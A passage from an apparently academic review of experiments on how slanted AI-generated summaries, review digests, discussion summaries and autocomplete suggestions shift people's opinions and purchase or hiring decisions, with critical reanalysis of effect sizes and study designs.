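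The source of the slant on that page is more realistic. The assistant answers from a collection of documents, which the researchers choose to be either for or against the system. A real search summary could become slanted in the same way, without anyone telling the model to take a side, if most of the pages it retrieves happen to agree.

### When nobody asks for a slant

A model may also have a slant of its own. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Yale in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, comparing GPT-4o's ordinary summaries of history with Wikipedia's. Their 1,912 participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

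The researchers randomly assigned each person to read both texts in one of four versions. One version came from Wikipedia. For the default AI version, they told GPT-4o only to act as a "historian and teacher". For the liberal and conservative versions, they used survey data to give the model a set of political opinions to adopt. The AI summaries were all factually accurate but differed in framing and emphasis. After each text, participants gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

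| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones did, and about as far as the deliberately conservative ones did in the opposite direction. Karell told PsyPost that even this was surprising because a short summary seemed unlikely to have much more influence than the Wikipedia version (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). The team chose events that few people know about. Karell thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks or the January 6 riot would probably have had no effect, because people already have firm views on them.

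Shu and colleagues attribute the default result to latent bias, a slant that a model acquires in training. But they measured the difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia, which would look the same if GPT-4o were neutral and Wikipedia's accounts leaned slightly conservative. The politically framed versions don't settle which explanation is right. The midpoint between their averages is about 3.52, with the default summaries 0.05 points on the liberal side and Wikipedia 0.05 on the conservative side. That midpoint may not be neutral either, because a model with a liberal slant might write a strong liberal version and a weak conservative one.

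The texts themselves provide better support for latent bias. In supplementary analyses, GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to many other events of this kind, such as race riots against Black people and protests against unions, even without the instruction to act as a historian. Shu and colleagues caution that other models may be more or less biased than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, but the conservative summaries had a statistically reliable effect only on conservatives. Liberals and moderates may have resisted a framing they disliked. But because conservatives did not resist the liberal framing, Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have clashed with the model's own leanings and produced less persuasive text. The default summaries had no reliable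 effect within any of the three groups. This does not contradict their overall effect of 0.14 SD, because dividing the sample makes a small effect harder to detect, but it does suggest that the effect is fragile.

Yale University's press release *AI's hidden bias* (2026) quotes Karell as saying that "querying an AI chatbot" for historical facts can influence opinions. Participants, however, read a finished text on an assigned subject and did not query anything. They saw no other results around the text and had no task to distract them. The mock search page is closer to ordinary life in that respect, although its slant is less realistic.

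### How far deployed summaries lean

Applying the health experiment's result to Google requires knowing how often real AI summaries appear on disputed subjects and how slanted they are. Audits, in which researchers run many searches and record the results, measure frequency much better than slant.

Shir Weinbrand, a PhD student at Queensland University of Technology, collected more than 17,000 Google results in Australia between April and June 2025 from searches about political issues, elections, politicians and political news. Nearly half produced an AI Overview, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), although Google had suggested it would limit the feature for news. Searches about political issues tended to get longer and more elaborate summaries than searches about current events. For some searches, most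 often those about political figures and sensitive topics, Google displayed a notice that no overview was available.

Weinbrand audited where AI Overviews appear and how Google lays them out, and concluded that they are "neither uniform nor neutral". The audit did not score which side the summaries favour, so the conclusion is not a finding of political bias.

Other audits have found very different frequencies, mainly because they used different searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), 13.7% of all queries produced a summary, but the rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Politically sensitive categories had markedly lower rates. A summary is therefore common for a question like "What should I know about raw milk?" but not for a politician's name. This makes it realistic for the mock health page to show a summary, though it would be less realistic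 on a mock page about an election candidate.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match in subject to the health experiment. It covers 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, 84% of which returned AI Overviews. The researchers varied the sentiment of the queries, for instance by asking whether something is safe or unsafe during pregnancy, and checked whether the answers echoed the wording. They found no evidence of this in the AI Overviews when they compared queries on the same topic and of the same question type. They cite earlier studies that did find AI search engines echoing the wording of queries, but those studies had looser controls.

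This is mildly reassuring about one source of slant. If Google's summaries matched whatever view the question implied, they would mostly reinforce what people already believed, and a mock experiment that assigns slants at random would imitate them poorly. But summaries can still consistently favour one side, however the question is worded.

Hu and colleagues found that when an AI Overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, their information conflicted in 33% of cases. Much of the public criticism of AI search is also about errors. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that Google's summaries included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, and that in an early test, ChatGPT Search was "confidently wrong" about the source of 146 out of 200 quotations. Errors like these can seriously mislead readers. But if they push readers in different directions, they won't shift average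 opinion the way a consistent slant does, and a mock-interface experiment that measures only average opinion would miss them.

None of these audits measured how slanted real summaries are on subjects like raw milk. Researchers could have people rate real and engineered summaries on the same scale, then test the real ones on the mock page. As a rough estimate, if a deployed summary were a fifth as slanted as the engineered ones and the effect shrank in proportion, it would move attitudes by about 0.08 points, or 0.05 SD.

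The figure of 0.05 SD could be too low, because the mock summaries only repeated facts from the results on the same page, while a real one may introduce claims the user would not otherwise have seen. If it is about right, an experiment would need roughly 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Xu and colleagues had about 400 for each version of their page.

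## AI summaries on shop pages, discussion threads and feeds

Shoppers can check an AI summary of reviews against the product owners' reviews just below it. Wang and colleagues built their Amazon experiment around that comparison. It is the most detailed test so far of what happens when an AI summary doesn't match the material it summarizes.

### A summary against its own reviews

Wang and colleagues recruited 278 US adults through Prolific and paid each $2.50 for about ten minutes. The participants judged a camera, a dog leash, a baby's changing table and a box of garbage bags. The researchers avoided products such as books, where personal taste would have mattered more.

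Participants first saw each product's title, photo and description from Amazon, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally the other. At each of these three stages, they used five-point scales to rate how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

The researchers reversed Amazon's summaries phrase by phrase, so the positive and negative versions differed only in their verdict. The reviews were real. The positive set contained the two top-ranked reviews at each of four and five stars, and the negative set contained the two top-ranked at each of one and two stars. Participants saw the text without the star ratings.

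Each participant saw the summary and the reviews in the same order for all four products, so someone who saw the summary first for the camera also saw it first for the garbage bags. Across the four products, each participant saw all four combinations of a good or bad summary with good or bad reviews.

Participants saw the first source alone and gave an opinion before the other appeared. This differs a good deal from a live page such as Amazon's, where the digest and the reviews appear together, shoppers can skip either, and nobody asks for a rating in between. Showing the sources in stages is a stronger treatment than putting a summary at the top of a search page. That placement also increased the summary's effect on attitudes in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

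### Directional influence

A good summary should raise ratings and a bad one should lower them, so a simple average of the changes would come out near zero even if every summary worked. Wang and colleagues therefore use a measure called directional influence:

directional influence = (rating after − rating before) × sign of the source

Directional influence is the change in rating multiplied by +1 for a positive source or −1 for a negative one. Suppose someone rates the camera 4 after reading the description and 2 after a negative summary. The change is −2, so the summary's directional influence is +2. If positive reviews then bring the rating back up to 3, their directional influence is +1. If the rating had dropped to 1 instead, their directional influence would be −1, because the person moved against the source.

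On average, the AI summaries moved attitudes by 0.64 points and purchase intent by 0.61 points in the direction of the summary. Half of the summaries were positive and half negative, so any general drift in the ratings cancels out. These figures therefore measure the same kind of effect as the 0.39-point slant effect calculated above for Xu and colleagues' search page, though the scales differ.

The average hides very large differences. Wang and colleagues' statistical model gives the following shifts in attitude for someone with an average previous rating:

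| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary shown before reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| Summary shown after reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

Negative summaries shown first account for more than half of the total. A positive summary did little in either position.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. A seller's description probably leaves most people fairly positive, and someone at 4 out of 5 can rise by only one point but fall by three. The model adjusts for the previous rating, but by the same amount for good and bad summaries, so it can't correct for this. A ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because negative summaries were still about four times as influential as positive ones after the reviews, when ratings were presumably more spread out.

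### When the reviews disagree

When the AI summary conflicted with the reviews, participants sided with the reviews, contrary to what Wang and colleagues expected. In their model, averaged over the two orders, the reviews had an influence of about 1.4 points when the sources conflicted, compared with 0.7 for the summary. When the sources agreed, the figures were 0.7 and 0.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

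People reading the first source cannot know that the second will contradict it, so the extra influence of the reviews must come from participants who saw them second. Those participants formed an opinion from the summary and then largely abandoned it after reading the reviews. Summaries did not change opinions formed from reviews as much. Even when the two sources conflicted, 46% of the attitude ratings stayed the same after the summary, compared with 23% after the reviews.

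Order mattered a lot for the summaries but made no real difference to the reviews, which supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that people anchor on whichever source they see first. If reviews can undo the effect of a summary, the summary's position matters most for shoppers who read only the summary. The experiment could not show how many people would do that, because everyone had to see both.

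Participants ranked the reviews as much more helpful than the summaries. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Yet in about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews higher when the summary had moved their rating further. The reverse occurred in only about 5%. Wang and colleagues infer that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them. That may be right, but four reviews that confirm a summary may be very helpful to a nervous buyer without changing their rating.

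Wang and colleagues also concede that real summaries are more measured than theirs. Amazon's summaries rarely criticize every aspect of a product, and a summary that did so produced by far the largest effect in the table.

### How often models change the verdict themselves

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often language models misrepresent reviews in summaries without being told to, and whether this affects what people buy.

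*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the measurement. A model summarises one Amazon review of an electronic product. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labels both the review and the summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change rate is the share of pairs with different labels. For example, one reviewer called a Samsung tablet fun and useful for the price but was returning it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary was mostly complaints, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative.

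The published rate of 26.42% is an average over all the models and over both product reviews and news interviews. For product reviews alone, the rate was 14.5% to 16% for GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models, and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini. These models are much less capable than the ones companies use today, so the rates are a poor guide to current shop pages. A digest such as Amazon's also condenses many reviews, whereas Alessa and colleagues tested summaries of single reviews.

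Labelling errors inflate the rates to some extent. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, about 15% of pairs (2 × 0.08 × 0.92) would get different labels even if no summary changed a review's verdict. That is as high as the measured rate for three of the four models. The errors are probably related, because the two texts are similar, and some mismatches with star ratings may not be errors. Even so, the true rate of changed verdicts could be well below the measured one.

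The most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. Changes from neutral or negative to positive occurred in only about 4% of summaries for each of the four models.

Alessa and colleagues showed people summaries like those in that 4%. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they picked examples with extreme changes and recruited 70 participants to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. They told their peer reviewers that participants chose the product about 84% of the time after reading a summary that wrongly made it sound good, and about 52% of the time after reading the original. Participants who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

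The abstract describes this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 62%. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* adds that participants chose between two manufacturers of each product. If so, indifferent shoppers would pick each about half the time, which is close to the 52% figure.

As expected, people prefer a product after reading praise rather than a lukewarm or hostile review. The experiment shows that a changed verdict can affect their choices, but it compared a misleading summary with a full review. A group that read accurate summaries would have shown how much of the gap came from the verdict and how much from having a shorter, tidier text. The result also doesn't apply to AI summaries in general. If 4% of summaries upgrade a product and each raises its chance of being chosen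 by 32 percentage points, the average gain over all summaries is about 1.3 points, and summaries that make good products sound mediocre would offset some of it.

### Summaries of discussions

A tendency towards neutrality can mislead in a different way when the source is an argument between many people. If 90 commenters support a ban and 10 oppose it, a summary saying that some users favour the ban while others worry about freedom would be true, but it would leave out that supporters outnumber opponents nine to one.

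Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested two kinds of AI summary on simulated discussion threads with 144 participants. One described the arguments in words, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages made participants conform to the majority more than the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarised threads seem balanced, and participants changed their opinions less.

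According to the CHI 2026 map's review, *Narratives and Perspectives* used GPT-4.5 to write the comments for six Reddit-style threads, some civil and some toxic. Participants saw the summaries before the comments and had a fixed reading time, so the exposure was close to forced. The summaries had no significant effect on how willing people were to join the discussion, but the discussion's tone did.

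The written summaries didn't argue for either side, but they misled people about the state of the debate. Whether that is harmful depends on the thread. Believing that an issue is evenly contested might protect someone from following a noisy majority, but it might also stop them from noticing that nearly everyone who knows the subject agrees.

*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which participants could join discussions on simulated social media. AI summaries improved the quality of participants' comments without making them systematically more toxic, but people engaged less with the threads. Comments also became closer in meaning to the summary, so even a summary without a slant can apparently influence which points people discuss. The drop in engagement does not contradict Govers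 and colleagues, who asked people how willing they were to take part rather than observing whether they did.

### Mock platforms with AI tools and AI users

AI can also help write posts on social media. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues put 680 US participants into groups of five on a mock discussion platform. They randomly gave each group either no AI tool or one of four: a chat assistant, feedback on draft comments, conversation starters, or ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. The groups discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for ten minutes each.

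Participants could ignore the tools. The assistant was used at least once by 94% of people in the chat groups, but only 64% ever picked a ready-made reply. Just 13% to 16% of the comments in the chat groups shared wording with the assistant's answers. Participants could less easily avoid reading what the other four members posted, and some of that text came from AI under a human's name. Even someone who never used a tool could therefore be exposed to AI writing without choosing it.

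All four tools made comments longer. Comments in the chat groups averaged 29 words, compared with 19 without AI. But participants rated the comments in the chat and conversation-starter groups as less informative and lower in quality, and every tool increased the number of dislikes. Møller and colleagues report that conversations got worse after AI was introduced into a thread, even among people who were not using it.

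None of the tools favoured one side, and the experiment did not test persuasion, but one result suggests how a discussion could tilt without a biased model. When people picked a ready-made reply, they chose one that agreed 49% of the time and one that disagreed 21% of the time. The share agreeing was slightly higher for universal basic income than for cats. If polite agreement is easy to post, a thread might look more united than its members are. Testing this would require knowing how often the same people agree when they write their own replies.

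In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) had 2,282 US participants download an app called Spark Social, supposedly to test a new social network, and spend 15 minutes discussing energy and climate. Each participant talked only with six AI accounts, which they believed belonged to people. The accounts ran on a version of GPT-4 and had assigned occupations, political parties and levels of knowledge.

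The researchers randomised the app's design, while the accounts worked the same way in every condition. One group got an ordinary feed with a "Like" button and the prompt "What's on your mind?" Another got the same feed under the name Curio, with instructions to spark curiosity and ask questions. A third group got the Curio name and instructions too, but their prompt was "What are you curious about?" and a "Thought-provoking" button replaced the "Like" button. Participants could ignore any post but had to stay in the app for the full 15 minutes.

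People in the curiosity groups asked more questions and wrote less toxic comments. They liked and commented less, but reported enjoying the app about as much and spent about as long writing. The changes did not detectably affect their intellectual humility (their willingness to admit they might be wrong). As with Møller and colleagues' tools, the researchers did not assign the AI text to favour one side, so it is unknown how 15 minutes with six unlabelled AI accounts affects people's views about climate.

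### Why feeds are harder to test

A mock search page has one summary at the top, and everyone in a condition gets the same page. In a feed, dozens of items compete for attention, and people scroll past most of them. Participants may never see a slanted summary in the twentieth post, and if so, the effect of being assigned to it will be small. Researchers can pin the summary to the top, but that removes much of the competition found in a real feed. Experiments that re-rank real feeds keep this competition, but the researchers don't control the wording of the items.

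Feeds also change as people use them. Every Spark Social feed began with the same six posts and three comments, then changed as participants wrote and the AI accounts replied, so two people in the same condition could read quite different material.

A more serious difficulty is interference, which occurs when one participant's treatment affects another participant's outcome. The usual comparison between treatment and control groups assumes that this doesn't happen. That assumption is reasonably safe on a search page, where participants don't interact, but it can fail in a discussion, where they read each other's comments.

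Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool shifts its user's opinion by 0.20 points, and that reading the comments of each groupmate who has the tool adds another 0.05. If all five members of a group have it, each shifts by 0.20 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.40. If the researchers give the tool to only two of the five, each of those two shifts by 0.25, because one groupmate also has it. The other three shift by 0.10 without having the tool. Comparing users with non-users inside the group then gives a difference of 0.15, well under half of the 0.40 effect of giving the tool to everyone.

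Møller and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole groups. The price is a smaller effective sample, because people who have just talked to each other tend to give similar answers. A standard formula for groups of equal size is:

effective sample = number of people ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

With 680 people in groups of five and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the experiment has the precision of one with about 486 independent people. The number of people who used the tools implies that each tool went to only about 25 groups. Because the experiment assigned tools to whole groups, it measures the combined effect of having a tool and reading what others wrote with it. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the share of members in each group who have the tool.

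Spark Social gives each participant a private network of AI accounts, which keeps participants independent of one another and lets a small sample produce many separate discussions. But opinions can't spread from person to person, and that spread is a large part of why influence on social media matters.

There is almost no direct evidence on slanted AI summaries in feeds. Govers et al. and Heseltine et al. tested AI summaries of discussions, but neither team reported a comparison of summaries that argue for opposite sides. Møller et al. and Neubrander et al. tested livelier platforms, but without slanted summaries.

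The closest work on slant concerns AI that edits posts or adds notes to them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) combines measurements of language models with a theoretical analysis of how opinions form in a population. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where the study originated, the models systematically changed the direction of users' messages on contested topics. This makes slanted AI text in feeds a realistic concern, but the study did not measure how the changed posts affect readers. Results from search and shop pages cannot fill that gap, because scrolling would weaken a summary's effect while conversation could spread it.

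## Slanted suggestions in writing and office tools

A writing assistant puts its text at the cursor, where it is harder to scroll past than a summary in a feed. Later work on slanted suggestions builds on an experiment that Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They copied the design of a Reddit page where someone had asked whether social media is good for society, and paid 1,506 US adults to write a reply of at least five sentences. They picked this question because people disagree about it but few have entrenched views.

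A control group wrote unaided. The other two groups saw suggested continuations in grey from OpenAI's GPT-3. In one group, the model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad. About a second and a half after a participant paused, a suggestion of at least two sentences appeared letter by letter, as though someone else were typing. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one or carry on typing.

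When a participant argued firmly against the model's assigned side, the model's continuations shifted to the participant's side. To counter this, Jakesch and colleagues inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete tool has no such instruction, so its suggestions would probably shift toward the view of a writer with a clear opinion. The experiment therefore simulates a tool that someone has biased on purpose.

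### Separating the model's words from the writer's

A separate group of 500 people judged whether each of the 9,223 sentences in the replies argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Jakesch and colleagues report that participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good. Those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad.

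These numbers come from a logistic regression and are almost certainly odds ratios, so the effects are smaller than they sound. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad. Doubling that percentage gives 76%, while doubling the odds gives 55%. Only 55% fits the other results. If each sentence scores −1 for bad, +1 for good and 0 otherwise, the control group averaged about −0.10, and each assistant moved the average by 0.29 points, or half an SD. The critical group therefore averaged about −0.39. If 76% of its sentences had argued against social media, 37% would have had to argue in favour, for a total above 100%.

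The model wrote some of that text. The software logged every keystroke, suggestion and acceptance, so the researchers could tell which words the participant had typed. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves. Another 25% were mixed, usually because the participant began a sentence and accepted the rest, and 11.5% came wholly from the model. About one participant in four accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the reply.

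The logs make it possible to estimate how far copying alone would tilt the replies, even if nobody typed anything different:

shift from copying = share of text accepted × average slant of the accepted text

*Reactive Writers*, a reanalysis of 1,291 of these sessions, found that participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from its suggestions. The judges labelled a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of full sentences took the intended side, compared with 62% of the endings the model added to sentences participants had begun. On the scale from −1 to +1, the average slant was therefore between 0.43 and 0.86, depending on the mix of full sentences and endings and on how unclear cases are counted. Copying would then account for 0.13 to 0.27 points of the 0.29-point shift observed in the replies. This assumes that people accepted suggestions regardless of slant, which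 is not quite true, since those who seemed to agree with the assistant accepted more. Still, the effect on the text is weak evidence that the assistant persuaded anyone.

Jakesch and colleagues considered whether people accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The shift was 0.38 points among participants who took less than 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Slower participants shifted too, so haste does not explain the whole effect. But participants set their own pace, and accepting suggestions saves time, so the quick group probably includes many of the heaviest users of the suggestions.

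### Opinions after the essay

The survey that followed is better evidence of persuasion, because participants answered it without the assistant. It mainly asked whether social media is good for society. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant, a difference of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved answers by 0.19 SD in the other direction. Since the two effects are nearly equal and opposite, the calculation used earlier for search summaries gives a slant effect of about 0.2 SD and a presence effect close to zero. This slant effect is slightly smaller than the quarter of an SD that Xu and colleagues found for a summary above search results, even though these participants spent about four minutes with the AI text.

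Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because they worried that asking beforehand would make people feel committed to their first answer. The assistant shifted these recollections too, by 0.14 SD. Some people apparently came to believe that they had always held their new opinion, or adjusted one answer to match the other. The recollections are therefore an unreliable guide to who initially agreed with the model, and comparisons between people who did and people who did not are only approximate.

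Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who seemed to agree with it said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who seemed to disagree. About a third of those who seemed to agree thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, as did a fifth of those who seemed to disagree. This difference makes sense because participants who agreed had used more of the assistant's text.

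### New topics and an earlier baseline

Three years later, several of the same researchers published two preregistered experiments with a total of 2,582 participants in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the design in more detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

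In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, always in favour of testing. A third had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated subjects, to disguise the researchers' interest.

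People who had the assistant were nearly half a point more favourable to testing than the control group. The scale ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure", according to Science News. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, which would be typical of such a scale, the shift was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, about double what Jakesch and colleagues found. The studies differed in topic, model and length of suggestions, so it is hard to say why the shifts might differ.

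All the suggestions in this experiment favoured testing, so the half-point difference includes any effect of showing suggestions at all, whatever their slant. That effect was close to zero in the social media experiment, but that experiment used a different topic and an older model.

In the second experiment, which used GPT-4, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions were liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, long enough for most people to forget their exact answers. Those who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinion towards the AI's side, while the control group did not.

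An early baseline also makes the estimate more precise. If the first and second answers have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first removes a share *r*² of the variance in the second. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 49%, which improves precision about as much as doubling the number of participants. An early baseline also avoids relying on people to remember afterwards what they used to think.

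Some participants in the second experiment were warned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others were told immediately afterwards. Neither measure detectably reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "Nothing helped," which is a little too strong. If the researchers divided the participants evenly among a control group, an unwarned group and two warned groups, and the correlation was 0.7, a comparison between two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 SD. A warning that removed a third of a 0.4 SD shift could easily have gone undetected, though one that removed nearly all of it could not. The result also bears on demand effects, since a warning tells participants roughly what the study is about.

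As in 2023, most people did not notice the bias, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words, which is surprising if influence works by getting people to adopt the AI's text. These people are not a random sample, because they chose to accept nothing. However, the social media experiment suggests that people accept less from an assistant they disagree with. If so, those who accepted nothing were probably less favourable to testing than average at the start, and a simple comparison with the control group would understate how much their views shifted.

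### Why writing with an assistant might change minds

The group with the static list was included to test whether participants shifted only because they read arguments that had not occurred to them. The list had a smaller effect than the assistant, so reading the arguments in advance does not explain the whole shift.

Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the model persuaded writers by argument. Persuasion of that kind should build up gradually, but the replies in their experiment were slanted from the first sentence. However, the model had already started contributing text by then, and its words would slant the first sentence whether or not the writer had been convinced. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about how opinions changed.

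People may instead come to believe what they have written. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, described several versions of this idea to Dolan. People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe and adjust their opinion to fit, a process psychologists call cognitive dissonance. They may infer their opinion from their own essay, much as they would infer a stranger's. Or writing one side of the case may leave that side fresher in memory when they answer the survey, which is known as biased scanning.

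Suggestions may also influence what a writer thinks about next. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues) supports this with interviews and session logs. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then immediately replayed the session and asked what they had been thinking at each point. Several had been planning a sentence when a suggestion interrupted them. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, although they could not control which ideas the assistant offered.

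According to the logs, participants with an assistant got about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, in about 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on the screen for around 110 of those 250 seconds. The researchers calculated that the control group's pauses would have brought up suggestions for only 72 seconds if that group had used the same software. Participants with the assistant presumably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging what it had written.

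Bhat and colleagues then sorted the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness, global connections and addiction. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97. Much of that increase came from copied text, but the odds of participants typing something about the topic themselves also rose, by a factor of 1.65.

This second figure may exaggerate the assistant's influence. The model continues what the participant has written, so someone who starts a paragraph about loneliness will probably see a suggestion about loneliness, and would probably have kept writing about it anyway. The researchers acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global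 connections, although this comparison includes the copied text.

An assistant's suggestions can steer what people write about without moving their opinions towards its side. Two of the people interviewed disliked the suggestions and wrote counterarguments.

The list of arguments in the 2026 experiment cannot separate the effect of people coming to believe what they write from the effect of steered attention. It did not put suggestions at the cursor, so it should have weakened both. The abstract attributes part of the assistant's influence to people incorporating biased viewpoints into their writing, which may be true, but the comparison with the list does not establish it. People read the list before writing, while suggestions arrived throughout the essay, closer to the survey. Suggestions also responded to what each person had just written and could repeat a point several times. Any of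 these differences could make the assistant more persuasive than a list, even if writing the essay did not change people's views.

The results from participants who accepted no suggestions don't settle the question. These participants might have been convinced by reading the arguments, or they might have written about the suggested topics in their own words and then believed what they wrote.

A yoked control would help test whether people have to write with the assistant for their opinions to shift. Each participant in one group would write with the assistant, while a partner in another group would watch the same suggestions appear at the same pace without writing. If the partners' opinions shifted just as much, writing would be unnecessary for the shift. A third group could write while seeing suggestions they cannot accept, which would show whether copying the text adds to the effect.

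### Hiring evaluations

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) describes the experiment closest to ordinary office work. In it, 672 US participants evaluated Jennifer and John, two equally qualified candidates for a financial analyst job. Participants read both résumés, which then disappeared, and wrote about 150 words on each candidate using a GPT-4o autocomplete tool.

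Suggestions about John were always neutral. Those about Jennifer stressed competence for one group of participants ("confident in financial analysis"), stressed warmth for another ("social, friendly and approachable"), and were neutral for a control group. Participants had to press tab at least eight times to call up suggestions, though they did not have to use any. The exposure was therefore forced, and more deliberate than with a tool that offers suggestions automatically.

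Suggestions about competence increased the share of competence-related words in the evaluations by 3 percentage points compared with neutral suggestions, or four to five words in a 150-word text. Participants then rated Jennifer as more competent and were more likely to trust her to lead a difficult project. According to the University of Chicago, where the researchers work, participants offered Jennifer significantly less money than John after neutral or warmth-related suggestions, but the gap largely disappeared after suggestions about competence. They were also less keen to work with her. The suggestions made no statistically significant difference to whom participants would hire, and most people in every group preferred John.

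The shift in ratings could come partly from new information and partly from people staying consistent with a text they could still see, which is a simpler explanation than people believing what they have written. To produce the slanted suggestions, Liu and colleagues gave the model a slightly altered letter from Jennifer's internship supervisor, emphasising either competence or warmth. Participants never saw that version and could not look back at the résumé, so someone who read a suggestion praising Jennifer's financial skills could reasonably take it as a reminder of something in her application. Participants also had their own evaluations in front of them, as notes, while they rated the candidates. The researchers found no evidence that hiring decisions or salary offers changed more among people who had used more of the suggestions.

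AI can also influence hiring judgments without writing any text. Getahun, Shank and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* that raising an AI's recommendation increased people's ratings of a candidate's competence and likeability, and lowering it reduced both. High scores helped men more than women.

Single-word suggestions can convey a stereotype, even though they have less room for an argument. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) showed participants predicted next words, like those above a phone keyboard, while they wrote short stories. For each story, the predictions either followed gender stereotypes or went against them, for example by suggesting that a president was a woman. Some of the 414 participants wrote without predictions, as a control. In some scenarios, predictions that went against stereotypes led to more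 stories that did so, but participants overrode these predictions much more often than stereotypical ones, and most stories were still stereotypical. The experiment did not measure whether participants' beliefs changed.

### Email, documents and meetings

Few experiments have randomised the slant of AI text in other office software and then measured what people think or decide. Much of the research on email concerns control and convenience. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), for instance, presents a phone email tool that lets users choose which sentences to reply to and whether to involve AI, but it does not test slanted replies. Bhat and colleagues also note that the makers of most deployed autocomplete systems claim to avoid overt political content, so an assistant that argues about the death penalty does not represent Gmail well.

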